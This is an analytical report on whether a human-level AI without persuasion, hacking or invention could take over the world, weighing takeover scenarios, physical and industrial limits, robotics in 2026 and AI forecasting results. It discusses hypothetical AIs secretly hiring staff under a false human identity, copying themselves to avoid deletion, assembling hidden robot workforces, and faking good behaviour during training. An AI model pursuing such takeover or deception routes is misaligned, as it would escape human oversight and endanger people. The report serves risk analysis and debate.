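# Could a human-level AI without persuasion, hacking or invention threaten humanity? The minimum capability needed to reshape the world

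## The question and the terms it uses

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of humanity's future and people cannot reverse it. Speculation about it goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine cleverer than people would also be better at designing cleverer machines. Much of the present vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In many accounts, the machine wins because it can do something no person can, whether that is talking anyone into anything, breaking into any computer, or inventing weapons that would take human engineers decades to develop.

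Could an AI threaten humanity if it does cognitive work about as well as a skilled professional but has no special talent for persuasion, hacking or invention? If not, how much more capability would it need to reshape the world against human wishes?

### Why people ask it

People ask this question largely because of one kind of story. The best-known example is in *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. An AI uses mail-order biology to obtain advanced nanotechnology, meaning machinery at the scale of molecules, and kills everyone with it. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a very capable system could do. Nanotechnology is his usual illustration of a more general claim, that such a system could easily gain overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure if it had any reasonable channel to the outside world.

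Many readers never reach the general claim. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares told another takeover story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, called the story a "near-future sci-fi scenario". José Luis Ricón's essay *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022) collects more reactions of this kind. A user of the LessWrong forum complained in 2013 that nanotechnology added nothing to the argument except a needless air of science fiction. The researcher Ben Garfinkel observed in 2019 that many AI researchers who encounter short versions of the argument find it implausible.

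Part of the complaint is that a story with many specific steps is less likely to come true than a story with few. For that reason, Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) recommended looking at many alternative routes to catastrophe. Ricón's own worry is more about physics. He kept suspecting that nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and superhuman manipulation would run into physical limits that nobody had examined closely enough, so he excluded all three and argued from the fewest premises he could. This seems the right test, because it shows whether the whole argument depends on these extraordinary powers. If it doesn't, a reader can doubt nanotechnology and still have reason to worry.

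The test removes hacking to isolate the other sources of danger, not to forecast that AI will lack the ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, lists among the recent feats of frontier AI the discovery of nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, of the kind that let a user with few permissions gain control of a machine. Of the three abilities, hacking is now the hardest to dismiss as science fiction.

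### The abilities removed and the abilities left

Bostrom's book lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would be useful to an AI seeking control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on the book, summarizes them as follows.

| Superpower | What an AI would use it for | Place in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do | Removed (persuasion) |
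| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | Removed (hacking) |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Removed (invention) |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Left |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on taking over | Left |
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence | Left |

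Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilization can do combined. An AI could therefore lack the hacking superpower and still hack as well as a good security engineer. The question could be about an AI that lacks these abilities entirely or one that has them only at a human level, and people can easily misunderstand each other if they have different versions in mind.

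On the weak reading, the AI has the excluded abilities, but only at an ordinary skilled-human level. Ricón's hypothetical AI is close to this. It cannot manipulate people any better than the most skilled human con artist, though that limit is well above ordinary skill. On the strict reading, the AI cannot persuade, hack or invent at all. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion described something like this, a trading system that only ever learns to place buy and sell orders, yet trades so well that it acquires a very large share of the world's assets. Another participant replied that the world would permanently shut its stock markets before tolerating that. The system can influence the world only through trading, so its power depends on whether people let it keep trading.

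The abilities the question removes overlap with those it leaves more than the table suggests. Designing a better AI is a form of invention, so an AI that cannot invent cannot improve itself through research, although it could still run on more or faster hardware. Earning money usually involves some selling, and so some persuasion. On the weak reading, Bostrom points out, an AI with strong skills in AI research might build the social skills it lacks. Ricón excludes this possibility by ruling out recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI builds a better successor.

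The whole list also rests on the assumption that cognitive skill turns into power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed this in a review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom had suggested that a superintelligence would compare to a person roughly as a person compares to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the right comparison were an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant has a far bigger brain but no dominion over mice. Persuasion, hacking and invention are the most obvious ways an AI could turn thought into power, so removing them is a severe test.

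### What "human-level" means

In this report, human-level AI means AI that does cognitive work about as well as a skilled human professional, regardless of its speed or number of copies. Other definitions set different standards. Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at roughly the median human's level on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. An older definition, common in expert surveys and repeated in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), requires a system that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scale, discussed in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), rates systems as emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso or superhuman. These levels are based on human percentiles,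 and the scale treats breadth of ability separately.

These bars differ more than their names suggest. No one is a leading surgeon, tax lawyer and chip designer at once, so a machine that matched the best person in every field would be more capable overall than any individual, even if it did not beat the top specialist in any of them. Genewein and colleagues say that even expert-level performance across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. Real systems are also uneven, far above people at some tasks and below them at others, and the same researchers expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things from the start. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human" is not a fixed reference point. This is a fair objection to formal definitions, but "skilled professional" is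 much less vague than "human", and an argument about world domination does not require an exact threshold.

Speed and number make "human-level" harder to define. If one mind of professional ability ran a hundred times faster, or were copied ten thousand times with its memories intact, no single piece of its work would be better, but the whole would plainly differ from one professional. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes Bostrom's terms for these two cases. A speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, and a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together.

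An exchange on LessWrong shows how ambiguous "human-level" is. The post *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* compares such an AI to a colony of digitally emulated people who run fast, copy themselves freely and all share the same values. It tentatively concludes that the colony could kill everyone. One commenter objected that this was the equivalent of all humanity with perfect coordination, "which is literally a superintelligence", and that the first human-level systems might just as well think fifty times slower than a person. The objection is sound as a point about words, but it is better to define human-level AI by the quality of its work and leave speed and number open. How much speed and numbers can achieve is a substantive question that a definition should not settle.

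Yudkowsky and Soares mostly avoid the term "human-level" because it could reasonably mean several things. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), an online supplement to their book, they define two higher levels. Superhuman AI is better than the best individual humans at most hard cognitive tasks, though perhaps only slightly, and top humans may still win at a few. Superintelligence far exceeds individual humans and human institutions in nearly all cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues describe a superintelligence that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They stress that it would still be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

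The difference between superhuman AI and superintelligence matters because some of the people most worried about AI takeover do not think it requires superintelligence. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI starts out only slightly smarter than humans, and they call superintelligence "plausibly overkill" for causing extinction.

### What would count as a threat

"Threatening humanity" covers outcomes that require very different amounts of power. A large catastrophe requires the least. Sotala sets the threshold at ten million or more deaths and notes that human-level intelligence is already enough to cause one, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. Extinction is far harder to cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the term in its strict biological sense, in which no living human remains, so a disaster that killed billions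 but left survivors would not count. People live all over the globe and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that wrecked every major institution would need some further mechanism to reach the survivors.

Disempowerment means that humans survive but lose lasting control over what happens to them. It need not involve a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how it could happen to healthy, prosperous people through many reasonable decisions to delegate, which together weaken the institutions people would need to change course. They treat it as an existential outcome only if the loss is permanent.

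*How dangerous is human-level AI?*, the LessWrong post closest to the present question, uses "takeover" to mean that an AI has sole control over the future, whether or not it kills anyone. A takeover therefore disempowers people, but people could also be disempowered without one, if they lost control of automated institutions that no AI system controls either. Extinction can happen without a takeover too. A human-level AI that killed everyone would not control the future if it soon failed because it couldn't keep the electricity on or replace its own broken hard drives.

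Some formal treatments give these steps separate probabilities. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), one path to extinction requires that transformative AI arrives (probability *p*₁), that it takes over (*p*₂) and that its goals conflict with human well-being (*p*₃), so the probability of that path is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃. This separation is useful because it allows for a takeover by a benevolent system. But the scheme also assigns zero existential risk from AI to any world without a takeover, which leaves out human misuse of AI and the slow disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki describe.

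A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's terms, is a lead in power large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. His definition refers to "technological and other advantages", so the lead need not come from intelligence alone. The size of the lead needed depends on the circumstances. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination can also be harder than destruction, because the dominant party may have to stay safe from every later attack. Sotala defines a lesser "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a catastrophe but no more. Estimates of the threshold for takeover depend heavily on which of these advantages is meant.

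The early Cold War shows why a decisive strategic advantage is hard to define. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts that for a period after 1945 only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several senior officers argued for a preventive war, but Eisenhower recoiled at the expected death toll. Pimpale concludes that an advantage nobody would use hardly counts as decisive. He therefore includes "plausible political will" in his definition, which requires the holder to be able and willing to stop all rivals from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. This definition is sensible for comparing governments, but ability and willingness are better considered separately for a hypothetical AI.

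The question concerns only what an AI could do. Whether it would want to harm anyone is a separate and much larger dispute, which Ricón sets aside by assuming that his AI has the goal of making Earth uninhabitable and that all safety research has failed. Ability is a matter of reachable outcomes, which are the states of the world an agent can bring about, not just imagine. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* illustrates this with grocery shopping, which a person can imagine doing anywhere on Earth but can only do where there is already a grocery store. Similarly, an AI that understands the world reasonably well could form a plan to take it over, rate the plan very highly, and conclude that it has no means of carrying it out.

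## Physical limits on what a capable agent can bring about

An AI that can plan a takeover but cannot carry it out is in much the same position as a person who would like to rule the world. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* builds its argument on that comparison. Set out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. An agent can imagine far more futures than it can bring about. Anyone can imagine running every business on Earth and keeping the profits, but almost nobody could run more than a few.
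2. What an agent can bring about depends on its abilities and its circumstances.
3. A human-level AI understands the world and makes plans about as well as a person does.
4. Many people have tried to take over the world, and all of them have failed.
5. A human-level AI would therefore fail too, unless something that stops people does not stop software.

Most of the post is about the exception in the last line. It covers why people fail and whether each reason applies to an AI.

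Some of the reasons are about motive. Most people don't want to rule the world, or would find the effort exhausting, or fear prison and death. The post assumes a single-minded AI with the traditional example goal of making paperclips, so neither conscience nor fatigue would hold it back. But risk might still deter it, because if a takeover attempt would probably get it deleted, it could make more paperclips by quietly running its one factory until the engineers switched it off.

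The reasons about ability apply to an AI more directly. It may simply lack the skill or the starting resources, which according to the post probably depends mostly on how much of the outside world it can access. Competition would also hurt it. Rivals spot the same opportunities, helpers take a share of the gains, and everyone else tends to restrain anyone who becomes too successful, for instance through taxes. An AI could start an online business as easily as anyone, but it should expect ordinary profits. It could not count on exploiting the particular strengths of software either, because a world with one human-level AI probably has many, and others may already be exploiting those strengths.

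It is less clear whether an AI would be more fragile than a human. Even a brilliant strategist can die in a car accident. Deleting an AI's files is easier than killing a person, but it becomes much harder once the AI has copied itself elsewhere. The post concludes that a human-level AI could be more or less dangerous than an individual human, depending on details like these. A small change in its situation could determine whether it escapes.

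One commenter on the post attributed the human record largely to luck. The commenter wrote that Vladimir Putin has come about as close to world domination as anyone does, but might win only once if history were rerun a hundred times from when he was about thirty. On this view, a would-be conqueror faces a thousand obstacles, each with a 1 percent chance of ending the attempt. These illustrative numbers imply a success rate of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The commenter added that if someone built a thousand such AIs, maybe one would succeed. At that success rate, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 4 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. In practice they would not be, because people who had caught one AI would start looking for the others.

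Another commenter's explanation seems better. Human power, they argued, comes almost entirely from other humans. Empires grew out of centuries of activity by millions of people, and there is no existing post of ruler of the Earth for an ambitious person to fill. Premise 4 can therefore mislead, because dictators of large countries have had ordinary human minds and owed their reach to their position. Ricón makes a similar point about AI, writing that a small datacenter dropped into the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and that one sent back to seventeenth-century London might not manage much more.

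### How the three abilities extend an agent's reach

Suppose an agent wants a grocery store in a town that has none. It could persuade a grocer to open one, which would use other people's labor. It could hack a supermarket chain's planning system so that the chain builds one there, which would use someone else's equipment. Or it could invent a machine that makes food at home, so that the town no longer needs a store.

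Persuasion and hacking only change who directs the people and machines that already exist. An AI with unlimited ability in both could do anything humanity can do now, including fight a nuclear war, but nothing more. Invention adds outcomes that nobody can currently reach, which is why the nanotechnology story depends on it. Without invention, the AI is therefore limited to roughly what civilization can already do, and without persuasion and hacking, it can direct less of that capacity.

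An AI that couldn't persuade, hack or invent could still hire people. A plain job offer at the going rate involves so little persuasion that even the strict reading probably allows it. Much of the argument about physical limits depends on how much an agent could achieve by hiring.

### The brain in a vat

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, doubts that an AI could achieve much against people's wishes. Without human cooperation, he writes, a power-seeking AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". It would need faster processors, infrastructure to supply it and robotic limbs. He thinks it could get none of these unless its victims worked to give it control of vast portions of the engineered world.

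The usual reply is that an AI could pay people to cooperate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, gave this reply to a similar objection in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It argued that an internet connection is enough to trade stocks, rent computers, make phone calls and hire freelancers or even permanent staff. An AI that needed a cat put into a carrier could hire someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and that person would not need to know that the client was a machine.

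This refutes Pinker's word "impotent", but not the rest of his point. Commissioning odd jobs on a freelancing site would not give an AI control of vast portions of the engineered world, because the people who run ports and power grids do not take instructions from anonymous clients there. Ricón rejects Pinker's case against worrying about AI but agrees with him here. He writes that without nanotechnology, an AI would need either cooperative humans or a decent number of general-purpose robots to gain any meaningful advantage.

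In one of Ricón's scenarios, an AI relies first on people and later on robots. It sets up a company online, posing as a reclusive founder who wants to build robots, and hires a chief of staff to handle whatever requires a physical presence. Once the robots work reasonably well, the factory can begin to run itself. Ricón thinks the staff might get suspicious when so few people accomplish so much, and he is not sure that anyone can engineer good robots without trial and error and experts on site. The AI would also have to avoid harming the people it relied on, so he thinks it would not start by releasing a deadly pandemic.

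### Factories, energy and materials

Willing workers still need materials and equipment. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, made this point in a passage that Pinker has quoted and Ricón reproduces. Naam imagines a superintelligent AI that instantly designs a better microprocessor for itself but then has to manufacture it. Chip factories use a great deal of energy, import materials from all over the world and need tightly controlled rooms full of specialized equipment, all of which takes time to acquire and put together.

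According to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a cutting-edge chip factory costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. It contains hundreds or thousands of specialized machines that together carry out thousands of steps on silicon wafers. The most advanced chips also depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the only technique that can print small enough features. Each of these lithography machines weighs 180 tons and costs about $300 million, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes them.

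Naam's essay *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* describes companies like Intel as superhuman intelligences that work on improving themselves. Intel has used tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then ran the software for designing the next generation. The result was impressive, but the time per doubling stayed roughly constant, and no runaway improvement followed.

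He also offers a simple model in which the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 41 percent. The next gain would be a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 19 percent, and all the gains together would never more than double the first AI's intelligence. The result depends entirely on the exponent, which Naam chose by analogy with problems in chemistry. If difficulty grew only in proportion to intelligence, the gains would not shrink.

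Analogies from chemistry have also proved risky. Naam listed protein folding among the problems that were still hard after computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times. As Ricón notes, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system can now work out the shape of a large protein in a few hours, so better software removed that obstacle. It is much harder to see how software could eliminate the years needed to build a factory, so the factory example seems to be Naam's stronger argument. It also applies more widely than he needed, because robots, weapons and extra computers all have to be made in factories.

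In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, another part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI doesn't need to build factories while it can use ours. They guess that it could rely on human infrastructure for as long as necessary, running on existing computers, taking control of industrial machines, and using existing robots to build more efficient robot factories until it no longer needed human help. They point out that humans built a technological civilization after starting naked on the savannah, with no existing industry to use.

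This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI must first create a civilization of its own. It is weaker for an AI that cannot hack, because taking control of someone else's machines usually means hacking. Such an AI has to buy or rent the machines, or wait for people to put it in charge of them.

The AI would also run on computers that other people own. Ricón calculates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needs about 350 gigabytes of memory just to load, far more than a personal computer has. He infers that an AI could usefully copy itself only to large datacenters, where a few companies could stop it. Reviewers of his essay thought he overstated this obstacle. They cited methods for compressing models, and a simulation in which spreading the training of a large model over eight cities on three continents made it only about 3.5 times slower. Ricón concedes that he could be wrong if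 models shrink enough to run on ordinary unprotected servers.

### Cats and emus

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, attacked Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in a 2016 talk of the same name, published on his website, Idle Words. He said that Stephen Hawking, then one of the most brilliant people alive, could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier, even if he had devoted his career to studying cats. Cegłowski considered the comparison fair despite Hawking's disability, because an AI on a server would also start out without a usable body. Albert Einstein, who did have the use of his body, would still have had to use brute force. His intelligence would have helped him little, and the cat could have put up a decent fight.

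MIRI replied that people, unlike cats, cooperate and act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so someone with only a text channel can persuade, hire or blackmail them. That seems right, and it means that human intelligence is partly a weakness here. But of these three methods, only hiring is clearly still available to the AI on the strict reading. On the weak reading, the AI could also persuade and threaten people about as well as an ordinary professional, which is sometimes enough to get one person to do one thing.

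Cegłowski also suggested that if the gap in intelligence were big enough, an AI might be no better at thinking like a human than people are at thinking like cats. This concern applies to a superintelligence but hardly at all to a human-level AI.

Cegłowski uses his last animal story to argue that less intelligent creatures can frustrate even an organized group of humans with modern technology. In the 1930s, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were troubling farmers. The emus avoided pitched battles and scattered into the landscape, and the army gave up.

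MIRI responds that repeated encounters favor the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now they use traps, poison and birth control. Researchers have also developed a genetic modification that makes male mosquitoes father only sons. The sons inherit the modification, and eventually too few females remain to sustain the population. These examples show human dominance, but they all depend on invention. An AI that could not invent might improve its tactics from one encounter to the next, but it would have only the tools its opponents already knew.

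Ricón's answer does not depend on the AI inventing anything. He writes that the stronger side in conflicts like Australia's war on emus either did not commit fully or had to worry about public opinion, and he gives Vietnam and Israel's 2006 conflict with Hezbollah as further cases. An AI, he argues, would have neither problem. He is surely correct about the emus, since Australia could have wiped them out if it had cared enough. His argument also applies to an AI that already commands an army. But an AI that depends on hired help and rented computers has strong reasons to hold back, because it would lose both in an open war.

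### Smarter people with the same machines

In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Vinding imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would drive no faster, and people would have the same amount of energy and machines that used it no more efficiently. Smarter people might improve their technology more quickly, but he thinks they would soon run into limits. Most machines and energy technologies already achieve 15 to 40 percent of the efficiency that physics allows. A technology at 15 percent can improve by a factor of about 6.7, which is fewer than three doublings, and one at 40 percent by a factor of only 2.5.

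Vinding argues that building more machines also takes energy and existing machinery, however clever the builders are. He adds that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed fairly stable and even declined a little, so on his account growth was not limited by a shortage of thinking.

Vinding made this argument against the idea of AI-powered runaway growth, where it is strong. It applies less to takeover, which is a change in who controls the machines, because his thought experiment makes everybody smarter at the same moment and so gives nobody an advantage over anybody else. Existing machines are also powerful enough for the worst purposes, since starting a world war doesn't require more efficient nuclear weapons.

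He also replies in part that so many people operate the world's infrastructure together that he finds it extremely difficult to imagine another agent gaining control of it. This is close to the LessWrong commenter's view that human power comes from other humans, and to Pinker's claim about cooperation. All three see the AI's dependence on people as the obstacle, but that dependence will last only until machines can do people's manual work.

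### What robots can do in late 2026

Some robots already work reliably in chip factories, the places Naam had in mind. Two four-legged Spot robots have patrolled the equipment space beneath the factory floor at the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries' Singapore site since April 2026, as Choi Ran (2026) reported in *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스* for the Korean news site iNews24. They have walked about 900 kilometers and made more than 90,000 inspections, with a mission success rate of 99 percent. They read gauges and take the temperature of pumps and motors so that staff learn early about overheating or faults, but they do not repair the pumps.

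Robots that work with their hands are at a much earlier stage. GlobalFoundries will begin testing Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, which also makes Spot, in early 2027, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026). Choi writes that, according to the company, no other chipmaker has tried a humanoid yet, and that the trial is partly meant to find out which tasks Atlas could do in the fabs.

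Results from less demanding places suggest why the companies are cautious. The Californian company Figure sent its humanoids into 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that, by Figure's count, the robots finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials. A version of the model trained without the company's data on human behavior managed 9 percent. Even at 56 percent, a robot given ten such tasks in a row, with no second attempts, would complete all ten only about 0.3 percent of the time.

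Soft materials are particularly hard for robots to handle. Chinese garment factories are trying out robots from Aitu, and *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes the difficulty of separating two pieces of fabric. The robot distorts the cloth if it uses too much force and cannot pick it up if it uses too little.

Humanoid robots are still few in number. Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year up to then, according to figures from the market analysts Counterpoint Research, reported by the industry site HumanoidMegaHub. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. The logistics company GXO aims to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids in warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News'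 *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

An AI that controlled every existing humanoid robot almost certainly could not keep a chip factory running, let alone the mines, power stations and shipping lines that supply it. Conventional industrial robots are stronger and more dependable, but they work in spaces that people have arranged for them, and people fix them when they break. Pinker is right, for now, that an AI needs human cooperation for nearly everything physical.

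### Which limits last

A few of the limits are permanent. No agent can get more work out of an engine than physics allows, or run a computer without energy and a way to remove heat. Ricón points out that physics also limits how much computation a given volume of matter can perform, and that practical constraints such as cooling and materials will stop anyone long before they approach that limit. These physical limits rule out some of the more extreme claims about superintelligence. They offer little protection against takeover, however, because what civilization can already do is destructive enough, even though it falls far below them.

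An AI will also always need hands, factories and supplies, but nothing in physics requires the hands to be human. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an AI could in principle start from human infrastructure and end with its own. Each step takes time. A chip factory takes two to four years to build. A new kind of robot takes an unknown number of rounds of building and testing, which slow down any research that involves the physical world. Vinding's efficiency limits add further delay, because an AI that cannot make machines much better must make many more of them.

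Time protects people only if they notice what is happening and can still respond. An AI secretly assembling a robot workforce would have to buy parts, lease buildings and draw a lot of electricity. A chip factory would be even harder to hide, because a single company makes the essential machines and each weighs 180 tons. These look like serious obstacles for an AI acting alone and without the excluded abilities, and a delay of several years would give people many chances to find out.

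The delay offers much less protection if people do the building themselves. Human engineers can still invent even if the AI cannot, and companies such as Figure, Boston Dynamics and Apptronik have commercial reasons to make robots that can replace human hands. If they succeed, the main physical obstacle to a takeover will shrink without the AI doing anything suspicious.

Another commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* pointed out that whoever builds an army has to train soldiers and keep them from stealing supplies, deserting to the enemy or overthrowing their commander. Human institutions have learned a great deal about how to do this. An army of capable, completely loyal robots would not need that knowledge, and neither would a company whose robot employees never left for a better salary. If robots were scarce, their owner could put them only in the critical positions and leave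 the rest of the work to people. The commenter did not know how many humans such a mixed team could match, but thought the effect could be huge.

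## Limits on what can be known and predicted

An AI with a loyal robot workforce would still have to decide what to do with it. No intelligence could have all the foresight that many takeover stories give the AI, which plans far ahead by predicting how people, markets and governments will react to each of its moves. A game of pinball illustrates this limit.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger analyzed a simplified pinball table for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term prospects of AI. Three disks stand in a triangle on its flat, frictionless board, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them.

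Suppose the ball heads for a disk of radius *R* along a line that misses the disk's center by a distance *b*. It hits the surface at an angle θ, where *b* = *R* sin θ, and the bounce turns it through 2θ. If the player knows *b* only to within a small error *db*, then θ is uncertain by *db*/(*R* cos θ), and the ball's new direction is uncertain by twice that. When the ball reaches the next disk, a distance *L* away, the error in its position is at least (2*L*/*R*) × *db*. With disks 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

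An error of 10⁻¹⁰ meters, about the width of an atom, therefore grows by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in 12 bounces. The error is then 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Measuring the ball's position to within 10⁻⁷ meters would let someone predict its path for about 8 bounces, and measuring it 1,000 times more precisely adds only about four more. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from predicting much further, because fixing the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain.

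Thinking harder doesn't help predict a pinball's path either, because the geometry is easy and the whole difficulty lies in the starting measurement. Heninger and his colleague Aysja Johnson concluded that some skills have a low ceiling for any intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates this with three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a machine cannot do better. Chess can be played much better than the best humans play it, and machines have done so since 1997. Predicting a pinball's path leaves little room for improvement, because neither people nor machines can do it beyond a few bounces.

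Like pinball, weather is chaotic, and nobody can forecast it in detail more than about ten days ahead. Parts of the human brain may be chaotic too. According to AI Impacts, chaos among neurons typically ruins a detailed prediction in less than a second. An AI therefore could not find the perfect thing to say to someone by simulating that person's brain and testing sentences on the copy. But people are still predictable in many ways, and a good salesperson can persuade them without modelling their neurons. So the argument counts against the most extreme stories of manipulation, which the question already excludes, but hardly at all against ordinary persuasion.

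### Long-range strategy

A human-level AI without persuasion, hacking or invention could still strategize. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that extra intelligence adds little to this ability. They reason that the future becomes less certain the further ahead anyone looks, until the best available method is a simple rule of thumb and a brilliant forecaster does no better than a competent one. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to work on moderately difficult questions, where effort improves the forecast, and to skip those that are trivially easy or too uncertain to predict.

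Barak and Edelman expect AI to be far better than people at engineering, where someone can judge each piece of work when it is finished, but only slightly better at running a company. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other consisting entirely of AI. To win by superior strategy, the AI executive would need plans like those of a chess computer, which may sacrifice its queen for reasons that are clear only after tracing an enormous number of moves and countermoves. Barak and Edelman doubt that such plans work in a world much less orderly than chess, or that a company's directors would follow one blindly.

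Barak and Edelman draw their evidence from tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored about 1.2 above, although the executives earned three times as much. They reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent.

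This evidence is thin. Lawyers and judges scored about 0.9, almost the same as the executives, and the table covers only a narrow band of human ability. AI Impacts suggests another explanation, that companies accept somewhat lower test scores to get executives with other qualities the job needs, such as charisma. It also rejects the conclusion that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people perform badly at many tasks that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

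One reader of *AI will change the world but won't take it over* wrote that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that people can't match, so the essay would have to rule out every such strategy. Another objected to classing science as short-term work. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof, and it was not obvious in between that the outline would ever be useful. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy wrote that an AI with a long-term goal of its own might behave well during training so that training would not change that goal, which would require no great strategic skill.

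Barak and Edelman's argument hardly affects the case of a human-level AI, because such an AI has no strategic edge over people. It matters more for how much extra capability would be enough. If they are right, making such an AI more intelligent would improve its engineering long before it improved its grand strategy.

### AI forecasters against people

Forecasting contests test some of these limits directly. They usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

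The best-known test of AI forecasting is ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, its questions come from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as the economy and armed conflict. All the questions are about the future, so a model cannot have read the answers. Lower scores are better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101, while superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier contests, scored 0.081. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017, about one year of progress, and projected that it would close in November 2026.

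In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably already caught up. One of the successful systems, Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones and searches for recent information on each. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and gives the final answer.

Good Judgment, a company that organizes professional superforecasters and has an obvious interest in the matter, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), written before the July announcement, put the superforecasters' score on market questions at about 0.039, against 0.059 for the best AI. It also noted that three of the four Google DeepMind models that passed the superforecasters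 on a preliminary ranking in March had slipped back by April. The human record is small. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's data, counts 57 resolved market questions and 521 database questions. The two groups are weighted equally, so half of the superforecasters' overall score depends on the 57 market questions.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having people and bots compete in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the score of a team of the best bots against a team of professional forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the people won.

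| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

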